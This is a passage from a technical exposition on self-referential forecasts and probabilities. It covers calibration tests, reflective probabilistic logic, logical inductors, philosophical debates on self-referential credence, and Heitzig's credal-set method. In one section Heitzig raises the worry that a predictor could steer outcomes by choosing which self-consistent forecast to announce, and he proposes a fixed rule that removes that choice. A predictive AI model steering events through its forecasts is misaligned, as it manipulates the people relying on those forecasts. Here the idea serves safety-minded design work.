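Adding more tests, such as checking even and odd days separately or only days that follow rain, doesn't fully solve the problem. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that covers every test ending after a fixed number of rounds. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass the test with high probability, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass it with the same probability by randomizing suitably. The proof again uses the minimax theorem. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence of expertise, at least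 when the forecaster knows how the checker will judge the forecasts.

This weakness matters especially for self-defeating forecasts. Against the threshold contrarian, the defensive forecaster's Brier score settles near 0.25. A forecaster who always announced 0.5 would score the same, while an observer who kept their forecasts private could score 0.

However, calibration needn't come at the expense of knowledge. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) describes a way to correct another forecaster's numbers without losing the information in them. Each time the other forecaster announces x, the corrector announces how often the event has followed that forecast so far. In the long run, the corrector's Brier score is no worse than the refinement part of the other forecaster's score. Applied to the forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 above, this method soon gives forecasts of 0 and 1.

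Suppose a person always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were true. The same paper shows that if the forecasts are calibrated, no other fixed response to any of them would have brought noticeably better results in the long run. This holds for every bounded measure of gains and losses. But the comparison changes only the person's actions and not the outcomes, so it leaves out any effect a different forecast would have had on the event.

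## Reasoners that see their own probabilities only approximately

A reasoner that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities can make its own forecasts wrong, even if no one hears them. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%", which is true if the reasoner gives it 29 percent and false if the reasoner gives it 30 percent. The statement is a threshold contrarian with t = 0.3, except that its truth depends on what the reasoner believes instead of what a forecaster announces. Two proposals from AI researchers avoid the paradox by limiting how exactly a reasoner can know or use its own probabilities.

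### The conflict with exact self-knowledge

Suppose a reasoner gives each sentence φ of a formal language a probability P(φ). These probabilities are coherent if P(φ) is the total weight of the possible worlds in which φ is true. Theorems then have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and P(φ) equals P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). The language also has a symbol for P, so "P(φ) < 0.3" is a sentence and has its own probability.

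Kurt Gödel's diagonal lemma, the logician's version of the program that contains a question about itself, supplies a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "P(G) < 1". Exact self-knowledge would mean that for every φ and all rational numbers a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

No coherent P satisfies this condition, as *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains:

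- If P(G) is below 1, the reasoner is certain that it is below 1. But that is what G states, so P(G) = 1.
- If P(G) = 1, the reasoner is certain of G, and therefore certain that P(G) is below 1. By the condition, P(G) really is below 1.

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own truth. The argument about G is nearly the same, with "has probability 1" in place of "is true".

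### Certainty about open intervals

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* calls a loophole in Tarski's theorem. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the four had worked on the problem at a workshop.) They kept only one direction of the condition, now called the probabilistic reflection principle:

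if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

By the same argument as before, P(G) still cannot be below 1, so P(G) = 1. The reasoner is then certain of G, and so wrongly certain that P(G) is below 1. But it is right about P(G) to any finite precision. Because P(G) lies between 0.999 and 1.001, the reasoner is certain that P(G) is above 0.999, and likewise above 0.999999 and every other rational number below 1.

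No real number is below 1 and also above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. But a real number can satisfy any finite selection of these bounds, so the reasoner can believe without logical contradiction that P(G) satisfies all of them. In the worlds the reasoner considers possible, P(G) is infinitesimally less than 1.

The reasoner has nonetheless become certain of a falsehood, since G is the claim that P(G) is below 1. Its answer of 1 has the largest possible error, whereas 0.999 would have made G true and missed by only 0.001. The reflection principle keeps the reasoner's beliefs consistent with one another without making them accurate.

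The 30 percent statement is less of a problem. Let H be this statement, which is equivalent to "P(H) < 0.3". If P(H) were below 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore certain of H. If P(H) were above 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that H was false. Both cases are contradictory, so P(H) = 0.3. The reasoner assigns a 30 percent chance to P(H) being very slightly below 0.3 and a 70 percent chance to it not being below 0.3. It is certain that P(H) is above 0.2999 and below 0.30001.

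A reflective oracle handles an exact tie by answering at random. Here the reasoner's own uncertainty replaces that randomness. P(H) is exactly 0.3, so H is false, and an outside observer who knows P can tell that it is false.

### Why the proof needs open intervals

To show that such a P exists, the proof starts with any candidate P and forms the set of every coherent Q that assigns probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b" whenever a < P(φ) < b. This set is never empty, and it contains every mixture of two of its members. A candidate that belongs to its own set satisfies the reflection principle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a candidate exists, provided that the sets are closed under limits.

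Suppose the candidates P₁, P₂, … converge to P, and Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, where each Qₖ assigns probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b" whenever a < Pₖ(φ) < b. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₖ(φ) < b for every large enough k, because Pₖ(φ) converges to P(φ) and the inequalities are strict. Those Qₖ all assign probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b", so their limit Q does too.

This step fails with closed intervals. Let Pₖ(H) = 0.3 − 1/k. Each Qₖ assigns probability 1 to the value being below 0.3, and therefore so does Q. But the limit is P(H) = 0.3, which lies in the closed interval [0.3, 0.3], so a rule for closed intervals would require Q to assign probability 1 to the value being exactly 0.3.

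### What the reflection principle leaves out

The proof gives no method for computing P. The reasoner also can't know that it satisfies the principle, because a contradiction follows if P gives probability 1 to the general statement of the principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the stronger result that the reasoner cannot give any positive probability to the statement that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy the principle.

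A sentence K that is equivalent to "P(if R then K) < 1" shows why. Suppose R and K are both true. Then P(if R then K) is below 1, and by the principle the reasoner is certain of this. It is therefore certain of K, which makes P(if R then K) equal to 1, a contradiction. So R rules out K, and the reasoner can prove this. "If R then K" is therefore true only in worlds where R is false, and its probability is 1 − r. Since that is below 1, the reasoner is certain that it is below 1 and so is certain of K, which again makes P(if R then K) equal to 1, a contradiction.

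This result ended a plan to let a reasoner strengthen itself by repeatedly conditioning on its own reflection principle.

A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* found a problem for decisions too. Let D be equivalent to "P(D) < 0.1", so that P(D) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if D is false and nothing if D is true, while option B always pays 5. A appears to be worth 9. But if the agent is certain that it will choose B, the principle barely restricts what it believes would be the case if it chose A. It can consistently believe that D would then be more likely than not, which makes A worth less than 5. The agent therefore chooses B, as it expected.

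### Beliefs as market prices

A reasoner that runs on a computer can't be coherent from the start, since it would have to know every theorem. For example, someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π can sensibly give a probability of 10 percent to its being a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable reasoner that handles this kind of uncertainty and improves its probabilities day by day.

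"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and Pₙ(φ) is its price on day n. A slow process publishes theorems as the days pass. For example, by day n it might have published everything provable from the standard axioms of arithmetic in at most n characters.

A trader is a program that writes a trading rule for each day. The rule for day n specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficient if the time to write the rule grows only polynomially with n. A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

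The market is circular because the rule depends on the same day's prices, and those prices depend on the trades the rule produces. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. A rule may combine prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and a restricted division that never divides by a number below 1, all of which preserve continuity.

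This is coarse price access. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as seeing prices with only finite precision. Strictly speaking, the rule receives the exact price but cannot react abruptly to it. The reaction can still be very steep, and it can get steeper every day.

### A trader that jumps and a trader that doesn't

A share in the sentence "My price today is below 80 cents" is worth a dollar if its price is below 80 cents, so a trader should buy it. At 80 cents or more, the share is worth nothing, so the trader should sell.

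Suppose one trader buys a whole share at every price below 0.8 and sells a whole share at every other price. Another trader's orders fall in a straight line from buying one share at 0.7 to selling one share at 0.9. The market maker, the part of the algorithm that sets prices, looks for a price x that stays the same under the adjustment

x → x + (number of shares ordered at price x),

cut off at 0 and 1.

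| Price | Order from the jumping trader | Adjusted price | Order from the gradual trader | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Buy 1 | 1 | Buy 1 | 1 |
| 0.79 | Buy 1 | 1 | Buy 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | Sell 1 | 0 | None | 0.80 |
| 0.81 | Sell 1 | 0 | Sell 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | Sell 1 | 0 | Sell 1 | 0 |

With the jumping trader, the adjustment becomes the threshold contrarian's reaction function, which has no fixed point. The gradual trader's orders pass through zero at 0.8, so 0.8 is a fixed point. These continuous orders produce a fixed point for the same reason that random error in the contrarian's reading of a forecast does.

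Only the fixed points matter, so adding a number of shares to a price does no harm, though it looks odd. At a fixed point the trader either places no order, buys at a price of 1, or sells at a price of 0. The trader cannot profit in any of these cases, whatever turns out to be true. When a rule covers k sentences, their prices form a point in a k-dimensional cube, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point because the orders vary continuously with the prices.

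The algorithm searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the trader could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. These gains total at most one dollar over all days. Repeating the adjustment would not find the fixed point, because each step near 0.8 overshoots ninefold.

The market maker also needs to resist every efficient trader, not just one. Garrabrant and colleagues combine these traders into a single large trader, which includes more of them each day and keeps each within a budget. The large trader would make unlimited profits if any of its members could. Since it can never earn more than a dollar, no efficient trader exploits the market.

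### What the prices reveal about themselves

The introspection theorem states how well a logical inductor knows its own prices. Take any sequence of sentences φₙ that a program can write down efficiently, such as one sentence about each day, and choose bounds aₙ and bₙ. (The bounds may depend on the prices, but only continuously.) For any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to zero, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to zero such that on every day n:

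- If Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the bounds by more than δₙ, the price of "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the bounds by at least δₙ, the price of that sentence is below εₙ.

Suppose the bounds are 0.6 and 0.8 and the margin has shrunk to 0.01. If the market assigns φₙ a probability of 0.7, it assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that φₙ's probability is within the bounds. If φₙ's probability is 0.5, the market assigns that claim a probability near 0. If φₙ's probability is 0.605, the theorem guarantees neither result, because 0.605 is within 0.01 of the lower bound.

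The reasoner described by Christiano and colleagues needs no margin of any definite size and has no early errors to correct over time. A logical inductor needs such a margin and makes such errors, but a computer can calculate its prices.

The paradox resistance theorem covers the case where the price is on the boundary. Fix a rational number p between 0 and 1, and let χₙ be the sentence "The price of χₙ on day n is below p". Then the price Pₙ(χₙ) converges to p as n grows.

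To see why, let p = 0.8 and suppose the price were 0.75 or less on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was 0.75 or less, and a fraction of a share that shrank to zero as the price rose from 0.75 to 0.78. Every share it bought would pay a dollar, because the price was below 0.8, and each share bought at 0.75 or less would earn at least 25 cents. If the price were 0.85 or more on infinitely many days, a trader could sell shares on those days and keep at least 85 cents for each, because the shares would turn out to be worthless. Either trader could limit its risk by waiting for earlier bets to pay out before making new ones, and it would still earn without limit. No logical inductor allows that, so the price can be 0.75 or less, or 0.85 or more, on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any distance from 0.8, however small.

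### Digits that no efficient trader can predict

Once the price is very close to 0.8, whether χₙ is true depends on whether the price is slightly above or below 0.8. A trader can't settle this by reading the price, because the trader's order must change continuously as the price crosses 0.8. It also can't calculate the answer in advance, because computing the day's price to many digits takes more time than an efficient trader has.

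A trader that uses a crude rule to guess the answer loses money, because its own orders push the price to the side of 0.8 where its guess is wrong. Suppose one trader's orders fall steadily from buying one share at 0.79 to selling one share at 0.81, and a second trader always sells half a share. Their orders cancel at 0.795. This is below 0.8, so the sentence is true, and the second trader has to pay a dollar for each share it sold for 79.5 cents. If the second trader always bought half a share instead, the price would be 0.805. This is above 0.8, so the sentence would be false and the trader's shares would be worthless.

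Traders have no bias to exploit only if the price looks to them about 80 percent likely to be just below 0.8 and 20 percent likely to be at or above it. Someone who buys at nearly 80 cents then breaks even, gaining 20 cents four times out of five and losing 80 cents the fifth time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the proportion of true sentences so far keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0.8, but this theorem doesn't show that it settles there.

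*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, compares these sentences to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in which a prisoner learns that he will be hanged on a day when he doesn't expect it. Both presentations describe a friend with a precise brain scanner, who asks how likely it is that at 10 o'clock tomorrow you will assign this very claim a probability below 80 percent. If you become confident that you will, you should expect the scan to show that you're wrong. If you become confident that you won't, the claim starts to look true. Your probability ends up so close to 80 percent that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it below that number.

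A similar limit applies to trust in one's future beliefs. Let ψ be the sentence "My price next month will be below 0.5". A logical inductor correctly assigns ψ a very low probability given that next month's price will be exactly 0.5, because ψ would then be false. It assigns ψ a probability of about one half given only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5. The self-trust theorem therefore uses conditions that take effect gradually. The theorem would be false with a sharp condition such as "next month's price is at least 0.5".

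### Limits of the market's guarantees

These theorems describe what happens eventually and guarantee nothing about any particular day. A logical inductor whose prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical, because it uses computing time inefficiently and has poor bounds on how quickly it converges.

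Paradox resistance also doesn't make the market's prices accurate, since χₙ is a threshold contrarian and no price for it can equal its truth value. If p = 0.8 and the sentences are true 80 percent of the time, the average squared error is about 0.16. An observer with enough time to compute the day's price to the necessary precision would score 0. The market does, however, pass a test much like smooth calibration.

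It is also debatable whether the price of a paradoxical sentence expresses a belief about it. Suppose the only trader is cautious. It buys below 0.79, sells above 0.81 and does nothing in between, and its orders shrink smoothly to zero as the price approaches either threshold. Any price from 0.79 to 0.81 then clears the market, so the order in which the market maker searches through possible prices determines whether the sentence is true. A bolder trader with the same information might leave only one market-clearing price. Differences in trading style therefore help determine whether χₙ is true, whereas for a sentence about π they at most distort the estimate of a fixed fact.

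Logical inductors also remain uncertain about some general laws. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who has seen every instance of a general law should become certain of the law, but no computable process can approach coherent beliefs that meet this requirement. For any given length, a logical inductor for arithmetic assigns a probability approaching 1 to the claim that no proof of that length will reveal a contradiction in the axioms. But its probability that no contradiction exists at all stays strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit.

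*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers the opposite choice, probabilities that assign 1 to every truth of arithmetic. Arithmetic cannot define such probabilities, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. One remedy is to require a definition only for the probabilities of elementary empirical sentences, which determine all the others. The definable probabilities then exclude arithmetical sentences, including those that refer to themselves through number codes.

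### Whether accuracy can require incoherence

Philosophers came to the same sentences by asking whether a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. A common argument that they must is that incoherent beliefs, which break those laws, are needlessly inaccurate. In 2013 Michael Caie argued that for some self-referential sentences, coherent beliefs are the needlessly inaccurate ones.

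Let B be the sentence "My credence in B is below 0.5", where a credence is a degree of belief. Inaccuracy here is the sum of the squared errors of the credences in B and in not-B.

| Credence in B | Credence in not-B | Is B true? | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | No | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

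The last row has the smallest error of any pair of credences, but its credences add up to 1.5. A believer can't reduce the error in B below 0.25, because lowering the credence makes B true. But when B is false, the believer can be fully confident in not-B.

Catrin Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 that a standard with this result has other consequences that are hard to accept. One follows from the table. B is equivalent to the sentence "My credence in B is below 0.5", which the believer can consider separately. If the believer's credence in B is 0.5, that sentence is false, so the most accurate credence in it is 0. The standard therefore recommends a credence of 0.5 in B and 0 in a sentence that the believer knows to be equivalent to B.

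Calibration, by contrast, favors the coherent believer in the second row, who gives both B and not-B a credence of 0.5. Exactly one of the two is true, as calibration requires. The incoherent believer gives 0.5 only to B, which is false, and so is not calibrated. Bas van Fraassen had used calibration to argue that credences should be coherent. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, summarizes another paper in which Caie criticizes that argument too.

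Caie's case against coherence requires that we count the effect of a credence on the truth of B, and that the believer can hold a credence in B of exactly 0.5. If the credence varied slightly and unpredictably around 0.5, B would sometimes be true, and full confidence in not-B would then be badly wrong.

### Leaving some sentences undecided

Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth starts with no sentence classified as true or false. At each stage it classifies the sentences whose truth value follows from the classifications already made. "Snow is white" is classified early, and "'Snow is white' is true" one stage later. No sentence is ever reclassified, so the process eventually reaches a stage that adds nothing new, and the liar sentence is still unclassified at that stage.

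Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* extends this construction to a set of possible worlds, where each world assigns probabilities to the others. A statement such as "φ has a probability of at least 0.3" becomes true once φ is true in worlds with a total probability of at least 0.3. If a sentence remains undecided in every world, it may be possible to establish only that its probability is at least 0 and at most 1.

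She also uses a truth predicate to reformulate the principle of self-knowledge as "if it is true that my probability for φ is above a, then I am certain that it is above a." "True" applies only to sentences that the construction has decided, so an undecided sentence such as the probabilistic liar is not a counterexample.

Christiano and colleagues objected that theories of this type set no limit on how many sentences stay undecided, and that these include many statements of real interest. Their own P gives H a probability of 0.3, which is more informative than a range from 0 to 1. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen, 2021) argues that a rational person should suspend judgment about the probabilistic liar, so on Bowen's view the extra information is no advantage for that sentence.

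### Axioms for probabilities of probabilities

In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) keep classical logic and ask which principles a reasoner can consistently accept about its own probabilities. "Typefree" means that probabilities can apply to sentences about probability. Their basic system includes the ordinary probability laws for finite combinations of sentences and a rule that anything the system proves has probability 1. It also gives a sentence of the underlying mathematics probability 1 exactly when that sentence is true. The system is consistent and proves no new mathematics.

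But adding almost any principle of self-knowledge makes it inconsistent. One such principle is the axiom that if P(φ) = 1, then P("P(φ) = 1") = 1. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "P(L) is not 1". If P(L) were 1, the axiom would make the reasoner certain that P(L) = 1, and therefore certain that L is false, which contradicts P(L) = 1. So P(L) is not 1, which proves L. But then the rule about proofs gives P(L) = 1, a contradiction.

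The corresponding axiom for uncertainty, that if P(φ) < 1 then P("P(φ) < 1") = 1, also leads to a contradiction. This axiom is a special case of the reflection principle, which the reasoner of Christiano and colleagues satisfies. That reasoner avoids the contradiction because it satisfies the principle without being certain of it, whereas in the axiomatic system every axiom automatically has probability 1.

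Cieśliński and colleagues also study a stronger system, in which the probability that some whole number has a property must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. This system is consistent but ω-inconsistent, meaning that it proves that some number has a certain property and also proves, for each particular number, that it doesn't. They consider this nearly as bad as a contradiction.

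The 2013 reasoner breaks the same standard law of probability, because it knows P(G) only to within an infinitesimal error. It is certain that P(G) is less than 1, and therefore that P(G) falls short of 1 by more than 1/n for some whole number n. But for each particular n, it is certain that the shortfall is smaller than 1/n.

The axiomatic system also rules out a principle that van Fraassen considered uncontroversial: given that your probability for φ is a, your probability for φ should be a. If P(G) = 1, then G is false, so the reasoner's probability for G under that condition is 0, but the principle requires 1. The reasoner can avoid this conflict only by giving the condition probability 0. But the condition is equivalent to the falsity of G, so giving it probability 0 means giving G probability 1. The reasoner can then prove that P(G) = 1 and must give the condition probability 1. Campbell-Moore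 showed that replacing the exact value a with a closed interval doesn't avoid the problem. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors preserves a version of the principle by using conditions that take effect gradually and allowing errors that vanish only in the limit.

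## Answers given as sets of probabilities

A predictor can also give an imprecise answer by announcing a set of probabilities, called a credal set, instead of a single number. People usually report such sets because they lack information. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler describe an urn with ten balls, of which you know only that at least three are red. The chance of drawing a red ball could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.

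Heitzig uses sets for a different reason. He worries that when several predictions are self-consistent, the predictor could learn to steer events through whatever rule it uses to choose among them. He therefore proposes reporting a set that a fixed rule determines in advance.

### Why a range that contains the truth is not enough

Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the predictor announces the set C. The baseline, f(∅), is the probability if the predictor gives no answer. The obvious requirement is that the announced set contain the resulting probability, or f(C) ∈ C.

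In Heitzig's example, a startup's chance of success depends on the forecast that its founder hears. The self-consistent single numbers are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the baseline is 0.4. If the founder hears a range with midpoint m and width w, the ambiguity unsettles her and pulls the outcome towards the baseline:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w)·f({m}) + 0.6w·0.4.

Many announcements then meet the requirement.

| Announcement | Resulting chance of success |
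|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.41 |

The predictor can still decide whether the founder will probably fail or probably succeed, and it will be right either way. Choosing the smallest correct set doesn't prevent this, because there are three correct sets with one number each.

Heitzig therefore strengthens the requirement. A founder who hears "0.7 to 0.9" might take only the 0.7 to heart, and her chance of success would then be about 0.67, which is outside the range. A strongly self-consistent set has to contain the reaction to every part of itself, including the empty part, which stands for a reader who ignores the answer. It also may not contain anything else. In symbols,

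C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

This is a much stricter standard than f(p) = p. The single number 0.9 fails it because the set {0.9} doesn't contain the baseline of 0.4. A single number passes only if it is self-consistent and equals the baseline, which means that announcing it doesn't change the probability.

### The least fixed point

Let F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C} be the set of all reactions to subsets of C. A strongly self-consistent set is a fixed point of F. If C ⊆ D, every subset of C is also a subset of D, so F(C) ⊆ F(D). F is therefore monotone for every reaction function f, even a discontinuous one.

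The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such an F has a fixed point. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) states the theorem for any monotone function from a complete lattice to itself. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every group of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. For sets of probabilities ordered by inclusion, these bounds are the union and the intersection. The theorem also guarantees a least fixed point, which all the others contain.

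To prove the result for sets, call a set C sealed if F(C) ⊆ C, meaning that no reaction to any part of C falls outside C. The interval [0, 1] is sealed. Let L be the intersection of all sealed sets.

1. L lies inside every sealed set C, so F(L) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. Since F(L) lies inside every sealed set, it lies inside L, and L is itself sealed.
2. Applying F to both sides of F(L) ⊆ L gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L), so F(L) is sealed too. It must then contain L, and therefore F(L) = L.
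3. Every fixed point is sealed, so every fixed point contains L.

Heitzig's predictor reports L, so it has nothing to choose. L is never empty because it contains the baseline. If people don't react to the forecast, f has the same value c for every set, and the answer is {c}.

### Building the set from nothing

A predictor can find L by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly. In the startup example, the first stages are

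∅, {0.4}, {0.4, 0.31}, {0.4, 0.31, 0.27, 0.23}.

The founder's chance is 0.4 if she hears nothing, 0.31 if she hears 0.4, 0.23 if she hears 0.31, and 0.27 if she hears 0.4 and 0.31 together. Each stage contains the one before. Every stage is a subset of L, because the empty set is a subset of L and F maps subsets of L to subsets of L. If a stage equals the one before it, that stage is L.

On a fine grid of probabilities, Heitzig's iteration ends with a set containing every grid value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.4. It never reaches 0.8 or 0.9.

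The stages may also grow forever. Suppose the baseline is 0.2 and readers react only to the highest number in the set, p, which gives the event a probability of 0.3 + p/2. The iteration produces 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, approaching 0.6 without reaching it. The union of all these stages is not a fixed point. Its least upper bound is 0.6, so the reaction to the union gives the event a probability of 0.6, which the union doesn't contain.

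Heitzig solves this by allowing only closed sets, which contain the limits of all their convergent sequences. The iteration then converges to a set that includes the limit 0.6. He proves that the set it converges to is always the least closed fixed point if a small change in the announced set causes only a small change in the reaction. Without that continuity, a least fixed point still exists, but the iteration may have to continue past infinitely many steps to reach it.

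### Intervals

A range with scattered extra values is awkward to report. In another version, every answer must be an interval, and F returns the shortest interval that contains all the reactions. The answer then has a simple description under two assumptions:

- The reaction to single numbers, g(p) = f({p}), is continuous and never falls as p rises.
- The reaction to a range never lies outside the reactions to the single numbers in it.

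Applying g repeatedly to the baseline a gives g(a), g(g(a)) and so on. These values move steadily in one direction and converge to a self-consistent prediction p\*. The answer is the interval between a and p\*.

The founder who dislikes ambiguity violates the second assumption. If she hears "0.98 to 1", her chance of success is lower than it would be after hearing any single number in that range. If she instead reacts only to the midpoint and the baseline is 0.4, the answer is 0.1 to 0.4, and announcing it gives her about a 0.18 chance of success.

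This answer leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig thinks it should, because a founder who started from the baseline and kept asking a point predictor would never reach either value. But whether the answer points to failure or success now depends on the baseline. A baseline of 0.79 gives 0.1 to 0.79, while a baseline of 0.81 gives 0.81 to 0.9. Estimating the baseline requires knowing what would have happened without any forecast, and near 0.8 a small error can turn a forecast of failure into one of success, or the reverse.

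Heitzig also offers a variant that treats all self-consistent predictions alike, by taking the least fixed point that contains the baseline and every self-consistent number. For the original founder this is the range from 0.1 to 0.9. She learns little from so wide a range, and after hearing it her chance is 0.41, which is far from all three of her self-consistent predictions.

A computer can use the 5,151 intervals whose endpoints are whole percentages. It rounds the endpoints outwards after each application of F, so the interval either grows by at least one percentage point or stops changing, and the process takes at most about a hundred steps. The result contains the exact answer, so it is never too precise.

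For answers made up of d numbers, Heitzig allows only shapes whose faces point in directions from a fixed, finite list. Every convex set is within 3d/k of one of these shapes, where k controls the length of the list. The computed answer reproduces itself to within the same error. With two numbers and an error of 0.01, k must be 600, which requires about 1.4 million directions.

Finding the least fixed point can also take more evaluations than finding another one. Etessami and colleagues show that repeatedly halving the range finds some fixed point of a monotone function on a line of N values in about log₂ N evaluations, while finding the least can require evaluating the function at nearly every value. For N = 1,000, that is about ten evaluations to find some fixed point and up to about a thousand to find the least. The interval rule has the same problem, because p\* is the first self-consistent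 value in the direction of travel and a halving search may skip over it.

### Testing the method on a contrarian

Suppose the red and green box accepts a set and flashes green exactly when every number in the set is below 0.5. Then f(C) = 1 if every member of C is below 0.5, and f(C) = 0 otherwise. The empty set has no members, so it counts as passing, and f(∅) = 1. The iteration runs

∅, {1}, {0, 1}, {0, 1}.

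The last step is to check the four subsets of {0, 1}. The empty set and {0} make the box flash green, while {1} and {0, 1} make it flash red. These reactions are again 0 and 1, so {0, 1} is strongly self-consistent, and it is the only such set. The interval version gives [0, 1].

A correct answer therefore exists even though no single number was correct, but the reader learns from it only that the box will flash one color or the other. The predictor knows that the box will flash red, because it always does after the announcement {0, 1}.

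The answer stays the same if the threshold is 0.01, although the single number 0.01 would then be wrong by only one percentage point. Under the weaker requirement f(C) ∈ C, the range "0 to 0.01" would be correct, since it contains 0.01 and therefore makes the box flash red. Heitzig's rule excludes this range because a box that received only the 0 would flash green.

But the weaker requirement doesn't always allow an informative answer. Someone could wire the box to flash red if the set lacks 0, and green if it contains 0 but lacks 1. Any correct set must then contain both 0 and 1, so the only correct interval is [0, 1].

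The method can also discard a good single answer. For the contrarian that misreads the forecast by up to 0.1 and has a threshold of 0.7, 0.667 is self-consistent, but repeated correction from any other baseline ends in swings between 0 and 1. Heitzig's set includes every number these corrections produce, so the interval version again gives [0, 1]. The result is more useful when the reaction is weaker. If announcing p makes the probability 0.6 − 0.2p, the baseline is 0.6, and a range never causes a more extreme reaction than the numbers in it, the answer is 0.48 to 0.6.

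Heitzig's rule is thus better at choosing among several correct answers than at supplying one where none exists.

In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) had found the set {0, 1} for a similar case. Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her degree of belief that she will be promoted is below 0.5. If she gives it probability 0, the most accurate probability is 1, and if she gives it probability 1, the most accurate is 0, so each member of the set supports the other but not itself.

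Campbell-Moore's operator applies the reaction to each probability in the set separately and leaves out the reaction to silence. It maps the empty set to itself, so its least fixed point is empty and gives no answer. It also allows several answers when beliefs are self-fulfilling. For someone who can do a handstand only if she is confident that she can, the sets {0}, {1} and {0, 1} are all stable. Heitzig's baseline rules out the empty answer and selects one answer when several are stable.

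She also argues against adding the numbers between 0 and 1 to the set. No belief of Alice's would make 0.3 the right probability of promotion, so 0.3 doesn't belong. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler make a similar point with a coin from a factory that makes only two types, one landing heads a quarter of the time and the other three quarters. The set {1/4, 3/4} describes what you know, whereas the interval from 1/4 to 3/4 includes probabilities that don't match any coin the factory makes. Heitzig's intervals are easier to report than his sets, but by this standard they are less accurate.

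Jack Spencer raised a difficulty for Campbell-Moore's account. If Alice's state of mind is the whole set {0, 1} and she can tell that it is, a new sentence could refer to that set and bring the paradox back. Campbell-Moore left this problem for later work.

### Rounding the announced number

A predictor could announce a single probability to the nearest 0.1 and treat it as a range. This doesn't help against a contrarian box, which can react to the rounded number. With a threshold of 0.5, the box flashes green after an announcement of 0.4 and red after 0.5. Even if "0.4" means "0.35 to 0.45", the true probability of green is then 1, which is outside the range.

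Unlike random misreading, rounding leaves the jump in the reaction in place, and it gives the predictor fewer numbers to choose from.

Rounding can even spoil a correct forecast. For the contrarian that misreads by up to 0.1, a forecast of 0.667 is correct, but if the predictor rounds it to 0.7, the actual probability falls to 0.5. Rounding does little harm when people react weakly to the forecast. In the election where each forecast point above 50 adds 0.2 points of support, the self-consistent forecast is 52.5 percent, and announcing 52 instead produces a result of 52.4.

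### Rewarding an honest set

A strictly proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting the probability it actually holds, as long as the report doesn't affect the event. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no such rule exists for credal sets, which are sets of probabilities. Their forecaster prefers one report to another only if the first has at least as high an expected score under every probability in the forecaster's set. Any rule that never makes an honest report worse than a dishonest one in this sense must give every report the same score.

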